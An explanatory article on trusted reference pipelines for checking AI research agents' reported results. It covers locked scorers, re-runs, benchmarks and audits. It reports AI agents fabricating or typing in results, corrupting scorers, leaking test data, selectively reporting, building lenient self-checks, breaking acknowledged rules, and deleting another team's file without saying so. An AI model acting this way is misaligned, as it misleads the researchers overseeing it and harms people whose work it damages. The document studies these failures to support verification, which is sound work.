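# Trusted reference pipelines for checking experiments run by AI research agents

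## What a trusted reference pipeline is

A trusted reference pipeline is a set of data, training code and scoring code that people have built, tested and locked, and use to check the results of experiments run by AI systems. It is used in machine learning research, where AI agents now write code, train models and report the results. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), a benchmark of whether agents can reproduce published papers, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their researchers as increasingly delegating the running of experiments to agents, while still judging for themselves which results to trust. Researchers can't rely on the agent's report for that judgment, because the report is what they need to check. A reference pipeline gives them a second number to compare with the agent's, from code that the agent did not write and cannot change.

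A research agent is an AI system that plans, codes and runs experiments and reports the results with little human help. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), defines these systems by who picks the next action and excludes any in which a person drives every step. Anthropic runs teams of these agents in parallel. Each agent works in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), where it proposes ideas, runs experiments, analyzes results and shares findings and code with the other agents.

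### The parts of an experiment

Suppose a team wants a model that sorts satellite photographs by land use. The team splits its labelled photographs into three sets and uses most of them for training. A smaller share, the validation set, helps the team choose between versions of the model. The rest is held-out data. These test examples and their labels must not influence training or the choice of model, because a model can do well on photographs it has already processed without learning anything that carries over to new ones.

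The training script builds the model and adjusts its parameters on the training photographs. The scorer is the code that takes the finished model, or its predictions, and computes the metric, which here could be accuracy, the percentage of test photographs that the model labels correctly. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random, and the seed is the number that fixes those random choices. A different seed changes the score a little even though the method is the same. The baseline is the existing method whose score a new method must beat.

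With this task, a research agent reads the code, guesses at an improvement (such as a different learning rate), edits the training script, launches it, reads the score from the log, and either builds on the change or drops it. After enough rounds, it writes a report with a sentence like "the new schedule raises accuracy from 78.1% to 79.4%." Both figures are reported scores, meaning numbers the agent states. The agent may have used the validation photographs instead of the test ones, kept only the best result from ten seeds, or altered the scorer while fixing a crash. It may also have written down a number that no run produced. To guard against this, Salunkhe and colleagues gave a run zero if its number was copied from the paper or typed into the code as a constant. Someone who reads only the report can't tell any of these cases from an honest result.

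### Three uses of a reference

A reference score is the number that a frozen scorer gives for the same model or code. "Frozen" means that the agent cannot change the files and that people can detect any change, usually with a cryptographic fingerprint. This is a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character in the file changes. People use a frozen pipeline in three ways, which require different amounts of work and catch different errors.

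The option that takes the fewest resources is to score the agent's model with the locked code. The agent can train the model however it likes but does not score it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this approach. Its agents rewrote training code over 1,197 trials in the main runs, and every score came from outside the code they could edit. In one task, which was to train an image classifier to 96% accuracy in the least time, an outer script timed each run so that the training code could not report a false time. A locked scorer cannot show how a model was trained, so a model trained on the test photographs would get an excellent, correctly measured reference score.

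Re-running starts further back, by executing the agent's own code again in a clean environment, with known software and data and nothing left over from the agent's session. *RSI-Atlas* (RSI AI4AI Research Team, 2026) does this for research tasks built from published papers. Its evaluator ignores the agent's numbers, runs the submitted code under rules fixed in advance, and passes the outputs to a separate scorer. Re-running exposes code that does not work as delivered. In the graph-learning tasks, two submissions from Anthropic's Opus 5 showed an improvement only after the operators repaired the code, even though the agents could launch their own jobs before submitting. The team reports those two separately.

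The third use is to compare the agent's work with a result that people have already established. Salunkhe and colleagues fix such a target for each paper before any agent starts. For one paper, on a method of adapting a vision-language model from a few examples, the agent must run its own experiment and reach 79.42% accuracy, within a tolerance, on a test set of satellite images. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 1,029 reproduction tasks five reference scores that people have verified. Such a comparison can reveal a mistake in the agent's code that every re-run would repeat. But an agent that has the target number can also report it without running the experiment, so a match is weak evidence until someone has traced the number to a run.

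A bigger limitation is that somebody must already have the answer, and new research by definition lacks one. *RSI-Atlas* partly avoids this problem. Many of its tasks start from an older paper and keep a later paper's better result hidden, as evidence that an improvement is possible. The agent may improve on the older method in any way. On one task, which asked for a better statistical model of particle-physics data, both agents beat the hidden result.

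### Re-running and replicating

Re-running the original code is different from replication, which means writing the method again from its description and testing whether the result recurs. A re-run repeats any mistakes in the original code. If a script lets test photographs leak into the training data, running it on a clean machine will give the same inflated accuracy. Someone who rewrites the script from scratch will probably not make the same mistake, so they will get a lower accuracy.

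Replication takes more effort than rerunning released code, and its result is harder to interpret. Salunkhe and colleagues sorted 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference by what had been released with them. Where code, data and trained weights were all available, the agent mostly had to run them, and the best of four agents reproduced 41% of the papers. Where the weights were missing and the agent had to train the model itself, the best rate was 27%. Where there was no code and the agent had to replicate the work by writing the method from the paper, the best rate was 15%. People find replication hard too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort by Edward Raff, who tried to replicate 255 papers without using their authors' code and succeeded with 162. A failed replication may mean that the result was false, the description left something out, or the replicator made an error,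 and the failure by itself does not show which.

### The smallest example: autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a small set of files that lets an AI agent improve the training of a language model overnight on a single graphics processor. The design became popular, and Fortune (2026) reported that the analyst Janakiram MSV called it "the Karpathy Loop" and summarized it as an agent with one file to modify, one objectively testable metric, and a fixed time limit for each experiment.

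Three files matter. `train.py` holds the model, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and the training loop, and the agent may change anything in it. `prepare.py` holds the data preparation, the fixed constants and the scoring function, and the agent has instructions not to change it. A person writes those instructions in ordinary English in `program.md`. Training always lasts five minutes, which allows about twelve experiments an hour and about a hundred in a night. Karpathy chose a fixed time so that runs stay comparable whatever the agent changes. The agent may try a larger model, but that model has to improve the score in the same five minutes.

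The metric is validation bits per byte. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The scorer takes the token that actually came next and records the negative logarithm of its probability, so that a likely token costs little and an unlikely one costs a lot. It adds up these costs over the validation text and divides by the length of the text in bytes. *JANUS* (2026), which describes another system for autonomous research, gives the formula:

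$$\text{BPB} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i}{\ln 2 \cdot \sum_i b_i}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on token $i$ in nats, $b_i$ is the number of bytes that the token represents, and dividing by $\ln 2$ converts the total to bits. Lower values are better. The sums leave out special tokens that represent no text.

Scoring models in bits per byte rather than bits per token allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. Suppose one model splits the word "learning" into two four-letter tokens and gives each a probability of 1/16. Each token costs 4 bits, so the word costs 8. Another model treats the whole word as one token and gives it a probability of 1/256, which also costs 8 bits. The second model looks twice as bad per token, but both score 1 bit per byte, as they should, because they assigned the same probability to the same text. In autoresearch, the validation text is one fixed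 file that training never uses, and the scorer reads about 21 million tokens of it, according to the codebase guide *Autoresearch*.

The agent first runs `train.py` unchanged and records the score as a baseline. It then edits the file, saves the edit as a commit (a numbered snapshot in the version-control program Git), trains for five minutes and reads the new score from the log. If the score improved, the agent keeps the commit as the starting point for the next idea. Otherwise, it resets the file to the earlier snapshot. If the run crashed, the agent tries a few repairs and drops the idea if they fail. It records each attempt in a table with the commit, the score, the memory used, a status of "keep", "discard" or "crash", and a short description. The agent then moves on to the next idea, and continues until a person stops it.

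Autoresearch resembles a reference pipeline in that it has fixed data, a fixed scorer and a baseline measured under the same conditions as later experiments, but it doesn't lock the parts that are meant to stay fixed. The task instruction in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test case, lists what the agent must not change, including the time budget, the data loader and the scoring function, but this only asks the agent to comply. Failure-First, a small group that sells AI safety services, observes that neither file permissions nor code enforces the rules. Karpathy suggests that users disable all permissions before they start, so that the agent can work without stopping to ask.

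Making `prepare.py` read-only would not be enough either, because `train.py`, which the agent may rewrite, calls the scoring function and prints the result. `train.py` also sets the random seed, and a lucky seed can be mistaken for a better method. Other software can interfere with the experiment too. When a writer for the technology publisher O'Reilly ran the loop overnight, a linter (a tool that tidies code automatically) changed a training setting between commits, and the loop had no check that would have caught it.

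How much enforced locking matters depends on the use. According to one programmer's notes on the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, nothing technical stops the agent from removing the time limit or hacking the scorer, yet the written instructions were sufficient "at least for this setup and using claude." That seems fair for a hobby project whose owner can look through the changes. Written instructions are much weaker grounds for trusting a result that nobody will look through, and enforced locking exists for those cases.

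### Where the idea comes from

Scientists were trying to make each other's computations repeatable long before AI agents ran experiments. In 2019 NeurIPS introduced a checklist that asked authors whether they had reported such things as their data splits, settings and number of runs. Another tool is the container, which packages a program with the exact versions of everything it depends on, so that it runs the same way on another machine. The container that *RSI-Atlas* built for eleven image-recognition models, for example, fixes the versions of 117 dependencies. Checklists and containers help a colleague repeat work done in good faith, but they do little to stop someone who fills in the checklist wrongly or packages a faulty scorer.

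The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners released in 2024, used human-written code in another form. For each research area, people first wrote a template, a small working experiment with baseline results. The system proposed ideas, edited the template's code to test them, and wrote a paper on the results. The template gave the system a sound starting point and a baseline for comparison, but it could not serve as an independent check because the code the system rewrote included the scoring. In their survey, Ding and colleagues list the template and the choice of topic as the two places where people contributed to the AI Scientist's work. The AI Scientist's 2025 successor relied less on templates.

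Releasing code has since become normal in this field. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the seeds or execution records that an outsider would need to reproduce a particular run.

### What "ground truth" means here

The instructions in a copy of *autoresearch* adapted for Apple computers call the scoring function "the ground truth metric." The phrase is reasonable in a narrow sense, because a frozen pipeline can determine what a given model scores with given data, code, and budget. If the agent reports 0.97 bits per byte and the frozen scorer returns 1.02, the agent's number is wrong.

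Results depend heavily on the conditions of the run, though. Karpathy warns that results from autoresearch are not comparable across different computers, because a faster machine gets through more training in five minutes. His default model, for a data-center processor, has a depth setting of 8. In the Apple version, a depth of 4 usually wins because the smaller model completes more training steps in the time allowed. The better depth therefore depends on the machine. Ning and colleagues had a similar problem with their speed task. The published time for the starting code was 27.30 seconds, but the same code took 26.36 seconds under their own measuring procedure. Their agents reduced the time to 25.15 seconds, a 4.6% gain over the re-measured baseline, which is the one they used. Measured against the published time, the gain would have been 7.9%.

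Reusing the same validation text also makes the score a less reliable guide to how the model would do on other text, though the score is still correct for the validation text itself. An agent that tries a hundred changes in a night and keeps whatever scores best will keep some that suited the validation text by luck. Careful teams therefore keep a held-out set that plays no part in the search.

A scientific claim usually also includes an explanation of why a method works. In two groups of *RSI-Atlas* tasks, agents ran ablations, which are control experiments that remove or change one component to find out whether the gain depends on it. The evaluator confirmed 12 improvements in these tasks, but for 3 of them an ablation contradicted the agent's own explanation. Re-running the code would have confirmed those three improvements again without revealing the problem with the explanations. The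 *RSI-Atlas* team therefore wants each confirmed score to be accompanied by a record of whether the agent's controls support its explanation.

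## What goes wrong in the results agents report

Errors can enter an agent's result through the plan, the data, the training code, the scorer or the write-up. A check on one of these will usually miss errors in the others, so anyone who designs checks needs to know which errors agents make and how often.

### Kinds of error

Fabrication means reporting a number that no run produced. In one paper, FARS, an automated research system from the company Analemma, reported a difference in true-positive rate of about 10 percentage points, but the project's own results file recorded 2.2 points for the same configuration. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no result file that supported the larger figure.

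Misattribution is harder to notice because the number is real and only its label is wrong. In the land-use example, an agent might report 79.4% as the accuracy on the test photographs when it was the accuracy on the validation photographs. Searching the logs for 79.4 would not expose the error, because the number is there. An agent can also report correct numbers but describe the study wrongly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Fable 5 did this while helping to prepare that paper. The model presented accurate tables from the result files but made three unsupported claims about how the study worked, including a wrong explanation of what one script was for.

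Many errors are ordinary bugs. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriLoop*, describe an agent's script that measured how well a model fitted separate segments of a dataset. For each segment $s$, it should have computed the root-mean-square error, which is the typical size of the model's misses:

$$\text{RMSE}_s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i \in s}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is the true value, $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's prediction and $n_s$ is the number of points in the segment. The script divided by the size of the whole dataset instead of $n_s$. For a segment with a tenth of the data, that mistake would shrink the RMSE to about a third of its true value. The script finished without an error message, but every RMSE in the report was wrong.

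Silent substitution means replacing part of the planned experiment with something easier without saying so. It often happens when an agent can't find the data it needs. One paper submitted to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research with AI systems as the primary authors, reported a 15–30% relative improvement on real datasets. Chen and colleagues found no comparison on real data in the accompanying code. According to a comment in the code, it was creating synthetic data for demonstration. The scores were typed in as constants, so this paper also involved fabrication.

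Agents can also corrupt the scorer. Another Agents4Science paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of episodes that reached the goal within a step limit. The evaluation script added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting those episodes, which made the results look like measurements that varied from run to run. The false scorer was part of the paper's own code, but an agent could get the same effect by editing a sound scorer.

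One line of code can leak held-out data. If a training script saves the model whenever its test accuracy beats the previous best, the script is using the test set to choose the model. *VeriLoop* scans agents' code for this pattern. Information can also leak in from outside the script. NIST, the US standards institute, calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a test using information it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates.

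Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported number is correct. Suppose the land-use model's accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. On average, the best of ten runs will score about 0.8 points above the mean. An agent that reports only its best run can therefore show an improvement from a change that had no effect. Selection and leakage leave few signs in a finished paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an audit by Luo and colleagues that looked for these and similar problems. An auditor who had only the manuscript was right 53.7% of the time, compared with 81.5% when given the code, logs and other working files.

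Even a complete set of correct numbers may not support the conclusion. In one experiment, the AI Scientist was supposed to make a recommendation algorithm more energy-efficient. It reported an improvement in accuracy, but the new method used more computing resources than the old one (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, 2025).

### How often agents make these errors

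Beel and colleagues ran Sakana's AI Scientist with GPT-4o on a small task, predicting film ratings. Five of the system's twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Liu and colleagues add that four of the seven resulting manuscripts contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. This was a small trial of an early system, but the evaluators were independent of Sakana.

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in 80% of cases. The benchmark has 201 research tasks from workshops at three machine learning conferences, but the 80% comes from ten tasks that the team picked by hand to keep the experiment stage manageable. They gave these to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. Even if the ten were a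 random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 49% to 94%.

An AI judge that could inspect the code identified the eight cases. Human reviewers, who mostly read the papers, found fewer, although some noticed numbers that made no sense. One pointed out that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should score about 0.5.

*MLR-Bench* found that when Claude Code ran into a runtime error or a missing dependency, it tended to fabricate plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly instructed not to.

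*FabScore*, a later and much larger project with the same first author, examined 144 AI-written papers that came with code: 30 each from the AI Scientist, FARS and MLR-Agent (the *MLR-Bench* team's own system), and 54 from Agents4Science. A coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, listed the numerical results and figure labels in each paper as separate claims. It compared each claim with the code and logs, and ran the code when reading was not enough. Of 6,978 claims, it verified 50.0%, could not check 28.8% and judged 21.2% to be fabricated, which is about 30% of the claims it could check.

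"Fabricated" has a broader meaning in *FabScore* than here, covering any mismatch between a paper and its code. Of the 1,479 claims with that verdict, about 280 involved a wrongly implemented formula or metric, and many of those errors were probably bugs. In the largest group, about 520 claims, the agent had simulated or typed in values instead of running part of the experiment.

FabScore also had six AI researchers review the verdicts on 30 of the papers. They confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications that Claude Code had reported. Nobody measured how many Claude Code missed, but it may have missed many, because the reviewers confirmed 270 fabrications when OpenAI's Codex checked the same papers. FabScore still preferred Claude Code because Codex also made 67 false accusations. Unless the two agents divided the papers into claims very differently, 21.2% is probably too low.

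Newer models have also done badly on harder work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each attempted all 15 follow-ups, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work. The task descriptions set out the conduct the graders would require of the agents, including that every number in their papers must trace to a log. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the integrity check: 11 from GPT-6 Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 from Claude Opus 5.5. The other six agents, including Claude Fable 5, had no submissions that passed.

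The paper did not match its code in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work the agent had not completed. Held-out data influenced development in 23, and comparisons or conclusions were misleading in 21. Many submissions had several of these problems. Only two presented typed-in results as computed ones, whereas simulated and typed-in values were the most common problem in the older papers *FabScore* covered. Agents may have moved from inventing results toward misdescribing work they did, but the tasks and judges differ too much to be sure.

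The integrity check was strict, since a submission failed if it failed a single item. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of individual items, but only 73% of its submissions passed. When Lee and colleagues lowered the passing threshold to 90% of items, Claude Opus 5.5 went from 4 passing submissions to 9, but the six agents with no passing submissions still had none. A more serious concern is that GPT-6 Astra, which scored highest, graded all the submissions, including its own.

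People audited the FARS system, which ran for 417 hours and wrote 166 papers. In *FARS*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report that 55 volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The reviewers had the code, logs and raw output, and looked for eight kinds of integrity problem, from hallucinated citations to faulty experimental design. They flagged 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. About a third of the papers had only one reviewer, so a second reviewer might have flagged more. Two of the system's developers are also listed as reviewers.

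Reviewers flagged an integrity problem in 43.5% of the reviews that gave the lowest rating and in 2.0% of those that gave the highest rating any paper received. Perhaps weak papers have more integrity problems, or perhaps reviewers stop looking for them once they like a paper.

### Why these rates do not share a scale

Two of these studies cover FARS. *FabScore* found fabrication in 10% of its FARS papers, while the human reviewers flagged 28% of theirs. These rates don't conflict, because *FabScore* checks numbers and figures against code, and the reviewers also considered citations, logic and claims of novelty.

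The reported rate depends on what is counted, even within one study. In *FabScore*, fabricated claims made up 0.4% of all claims in the FARS papers, but 10% of those papers contained at least one. Both figures describe about five claims in three papers. Across the whole sample, 69 of the 144 papers contained at least one false claim, because the errors cluster in certain papers. With an average of 48 claims per paper, a 21.2% rate of false claims spread at random would have put at least one in nearly every paper. Other studies count runs. SciIntegrity-Bench, cited by Liu and colleagues, recorded failures or flawed output in 34.2% of 231 runs, but it used situations designed to test an agent's integrity, so that rate is a poor guide to how often agents go wrong in everyday research.

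Missing evidence can make a fabrication rate look too low, because a checker with less code has fewer chances to find a mismatch. *FabScore* judged about 12% of the claims in accepted Agents4Science papers to be fabricated, compared with more than half in rejected papers. But it could not check 68.5% of the claims in the accepted papers, often because code was missing or insufficient.

The models range from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, but *FabScore* and *Into the Unknown* together don't show whether agents are becoming more or less reliable. Under *FabScore*, the newest system, FARS, had the lowest fabrication rate, while *Into the Unknown* tested models from 2026 and failed 84% of their submissions. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because *Into the Unknown* set harder problems and failed a whole paper for one fault. Comparisons between models on the same tasks, with the same judge,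 are much safer.

### How much current models differ

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of its benchmarks compares how often agents built on 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and never reported the deletion.

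OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but rates also varied widely between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. A team that decides how much to trust research agents based on one model could be badly wrong about the next.

The benchmark's tasks are not research tasks, and an agent that respects a shared file store may still misreport an experiment. The headline of *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such behavior is a warning about settings where more is at stake. The benchmark doesn't test this view, though it seems plausible.

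Even the lowest rate would matter in automated research because agents run so many experiments. Autoresearch runs about a hundred in a night. If each had an independent 0.8% chance of involving a cheat, there would be a 55% chance of at least one cheat that night. A loop that keeps whatever scores best would also be likely to keep a cheat that raised the score.

### Error or deception

Some models break rules that they have just acknowledged. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied unprompted cheating in cybersecurity tests. It counted any action that the rules prohibited or that went outside the scope of the task. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five frontier models cheated at least once. When AISI asked them about it afterwards, they called the behavior wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier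 AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out. Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but made exceptions to them.

Other cases look more like carelessness. In *Into the Unknown*, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting. It then built a completion checker from the script's list of runs instead of the original plan, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned runs had never started. Lee and colleagues inspected the working records of 64 submissions and found this kind of lenient self-checking in 58.

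Claude Code's invented results in *MLR-Bench* are harder to classify. The paper suggests that the agent may have learned to prefer output that looks complete and free of errors. Such an agent could reliably produce false results without intending to deceive anyone, though it would still have ignored an explicit instruction.

Asking the model does not settle the cause. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* quotes Fable 5 as writing, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." The model wrote this apparent confession only after the source documents had been checked and its account challenged, so it may be no better as evidence about the cause than the claims it withdrew.

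People who check results mostly don't need to know whether an error was honest or deliberate. If a report leaves out four runs, the check has to find them whether the agent forgot them or hid them. Safeguards that need the agent's cooperation, such as asking it to list every departure from the plan, can catch honest mistakes but fail against an agent that conceals them. A scorer that the agent can't change works in both cases. Over many experiments, even honest mistakes tend to make results look better than they are, much as deliberate ones would, because an agent will look for a bug when a score is suspiciously low but may write up a pleasingly high one.

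Intent affects how far to trust a check. A check that catches 90% of accidental errors might catch far fewer deliberate ones, because a deceptive agent would put its errors where it expected nobody to look. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that more capable models could find ways of cheating that are harder to detect. The right remedy also depends on intent, since clearer instructions may help an agent that misunderstood a rule but not one that knowingly broke it.

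### Which check catches which error

Locked scorers, re-runs and provenance traces (which follow a number back to the run, code and data behind it) each miss some problems. Catching some of these requires a fidelity check, in which a person or an AI system reads the code and compares it with the plan and the written description of the experiment.

The tests in *VeriLoop* show how the checks complement each other. Its automatic tools trace numbers to logs and scan code for suspicious patterns. They missed the script with the wrong denominator because the report matched the log, which contained the wrong values. They also missed a report that drew an unjustified conclusion from correct numbers. When Yang and colleagues had OpenAI's Codex read the same files, it caught both. But Codex can't replace an expert on every question of interpretation, and judging whether an experiment supports a scientific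 claim often requires knowledge of the field.

| Kind of error | Check able to catch it | How the error can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Provenance trace, backed by a re-run | A script prints an invented number, so the log contains it and a re-run repeats it. Only a fidelity check would then reveal it. |
| Misattribution | Provenance trace | The checker searches for the digits but does not confirm the run, metric and data split. |
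| Ordinary bug | Locked scorer for scoring bugs, fidelity check for the rest | A re-run executes the same faulty code and gives the same answer. |
| Silent substitution | Fidelity check against the original plan | The checker works from the agent's own list of what it ran. |
| Changed scorer | Locked scorer | The agent can still reach the scorer's files or alter what goes into it. |
| Leakage of held-out data | Fidelity check, or a locked scorer with fresh test data | The locked scorer uses the same test data that leaked. |
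| Selective reporting | Provenance trace that covers every run, or a re-run with new seeds | The agent deletes unsuccessful runs or never records them. |
| Unsupported conclusion | Human judgment | The reviewer lacks the time, the expertise or the full set of results. |

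## Building the pipeline, freezing it and correcting its errors

A locked scorer is useful only if its measurements are right, and locking it makes mistakes harder to fix. Most of the work of building a reference pipeline therefore comes before locking the scorer.

### Choosing a result and securing its data

Builders start with a published result that they can score objectively and have the resources to reproduce, which rules out most papers. For *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) turned published papers into tests for research agents. They began with 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. GPT-5 extracted details such as memory needs and whether the code was public, which helped narrow the list to 90. The team reviewed those by hand and kept five. It dropped one paper because its results were specific to a particular small computer, and others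 because their datasets were over 300 GB or needed special permission. It dropped another because the model would have fitted in memory only after compression, which would have changed the baseline's score.

Published results can be wrong. *From Reproduction to Replication* (Kim, Wilf et al., 2025) reduced this risk by using only four papers, all of which other researchers had already replicated in a public reproducibility challenge. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu et al., 2025) chose 51 papers partly by their citations and the popularity of their code, which show that people use a result but not that it is correct.

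The data should then go into storage that the team controls, along with a list of the examples in the training, validation and test sets. CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce papers from their released code and data, lost a task because the code downloaded a dataset from an address that no longer worked. Sayash Kapoor, one of the benchmark's developers, reported this in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025).

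The team also has to keep test examples out of the training data. *Autoresearch for Data* (Drugov, Niklaus and colleagues, 2026) describes a Hugging Face project in which an agent chose the training data for a model that answers questions about images. Before the agent started, the Hugging Face team converted 17.3 million training pictures and 14,616 benchmark pictures into lists of 512 numbers, so that near-copies got similar lists. It then removed every training example with a picture too close to a benchmark picture, about 167,000 of 24.2 million examples. The check compared only pictures, so it could not find copies of questions without one, which make up 2,224 of the 4,241 questions in ScienceQA, one of the project's ten benchmarks.

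### Making the baseline reproducible

Next, the team freezes the software environment, usually in a container. Otherwise a missing library can make an agent fail, and the failure looks like bad research. Environment and dependency problems were the most common execution failure in EXP-Bench, at 29.4%. When reference scripts were available, EXP-Bench ran them in a clean container and sent a task back for repair if the output did not match the original paper.

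The existing method should reproduce its published score in this environment. Suppose the published baseline for the land-use task is 78.1% but the team's copy gets 75.0%. The team may have split the photographs differently, the paper may have left out a training setting, or the published score may be wrong. The team should find out which before freezing the pipeline, because otherwise an agent that only repaired a broken baseline would appear to have invented a better method.

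Kim and colleagues ran each paper's original code with its original commands to confirm the results. They then used that code's output as the reference. This matters because they shortened some training runs to save time, so the papers' figures no longer applied.

One run of the baseline is not enough, because the score changes with the seed. Several runs give a standard deviation, which the team can later use to work out the noise floor. One ResearchGym task is to teach a model new classes without making it forget the old ones. The baseline scores 86.75% with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, and the method from the paper behind the task scores 88.01%. That gap is more than three times the standard deviation, so even a single run would probably reveal it. If the standard deviation were 2 points, detecting the same gap would take many runs.

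A measured spread can also be misleadingly small. The CORE-Bench team ran each task three times by hand and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range that should contain 95% of further runs. Some tasks gave the same number every time, so the interval had no width. According to Kapoor, the grader then rejected answers that differed only by the computer's tiny rounding errors. A pipeline therefore needs a minimum tolerance as well as a measured spread.

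### Testing the scorer

The team can test the scorer with answers whose scores it already knows. For the land-use task, a file of true labels must score 100%, and a file with 30 errors in 1,000 must score 97%. A file that gives every photograph the same label must score that label's share of the test set. An empty file should cause an error. The team should also try correct answers in unusual forms, such as "Forest" for "forest" or a label followed by a space, and decide in advance whether they count.

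Zhu, Jin and colleagues set out checks of this kind in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), such as making sure an agent gets no credit for listing every possible answer. They also found that TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, counted empty responses as successful.

Sometimes the scorer does not run at all. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined saved TAU-bench results from the public HAL leaderboard. On 41 airline tasks, a general-purpose agent scored 13 percentage points lower than one built for the benchmark. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered the scorer, and the leaderboard stored those unscored conversations as failures. The scorer had run on only 51% of its conversations, compared with 98% for the other agent. When Liu scored the rest under the same rule,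 the overall gap disappeared. Readers could have spotted the problem if the leaderboard had shown the share of cases scored next to each result.

Deliberately breaking the scorer is a good way to find out whether the tests would detect a fault. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) tries out eight checks by adding seven kinds of defect to scoring code, one at a time. The checks caught every kind of defect on each of three targets. On the strictest count, which treats unresolved cases as misses, they caught 56 of 63 combinations. Two of the three targets used the same scoring code, so the checks may do worse on other scorers.

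Tests should also cover the connections between programs. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go out of date, describes a system for comparing research agents in which two components interpreted the same message differently. As a result, the system recorded every failed script as a success. Running one script that was certain to crash would have exposed the error.

Even careful tests miss faults that only a capable agent will trigger. When the CORE-Bench team built its benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%. In late 2025, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78%. Some of the answers marked wrong were correct, but the agent had used a slightly different technique than the grader expected. After the team regraded eight tasks by hand and removed the task with the dead link, the score rose to 95%. Kapoor concludes that people need to check a benchmark's last unsolved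 tasks themselves, because the grading is often at fault.

### Withholding the answer

A pipeline built from a published paper can also test agents on a problem with a known answer if the builders remove the answer first. The three benchmarks do this in different ways.

ResearchGym keeps the data, scorer and baselines from five papers but removes each paper's new method. The agent has to invent a method that beats the baseline. The papers give 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a different dataset or setting. Traces of a paper's method were usually scattered through its code, in settings, file names and shared functions, so two authors compared their cleaned versions of each repository and settled the differences. They had tried giving this job to language models, which did it poorly. To check their work, they put the missing method back and confirmed that it came close to its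 published scores.

The code that builders leave in a pipeline can influence what agents try. In the task about learning new classes, Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the code for LoRA, a general technique for adapting a model with little compute, because the baselines needed it. They worried that it would steer agents toward similar ideas. In more than 20 runs, every method the agents proposed combined LoRA with much the same second technique.

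EXP-Bench gives the agent a research question, an outline of the method and a codebase without the relevant scripts. It has 461 tasks and scores the design, implementation, execution and conclusion of each experiment separately. AutoExperiment, by Kim and colleagues, leaves most of the code in place but removes the contents of one or more key functions. The four papers have 85 of these removable functions in total. The agent has to rewrite the missing ones and run the experiment, and every result must be within 5% of the original code's result.

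| Benchmark | Agent and model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ResearchGym, 2026 | The team's own agent with GPT-5 | Beat the baseline in 1 of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of sub-tasks |
| | Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex | Completed 62.6% of sub-tasks |
| | Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 | Completed 43.2% of sub-tasks |
| EXP-Bench, 2025 | OpenHands with o3-mini | 1.4% of tasks correct in design, implementation and conclusion, or 0.5% if the code also had to run |
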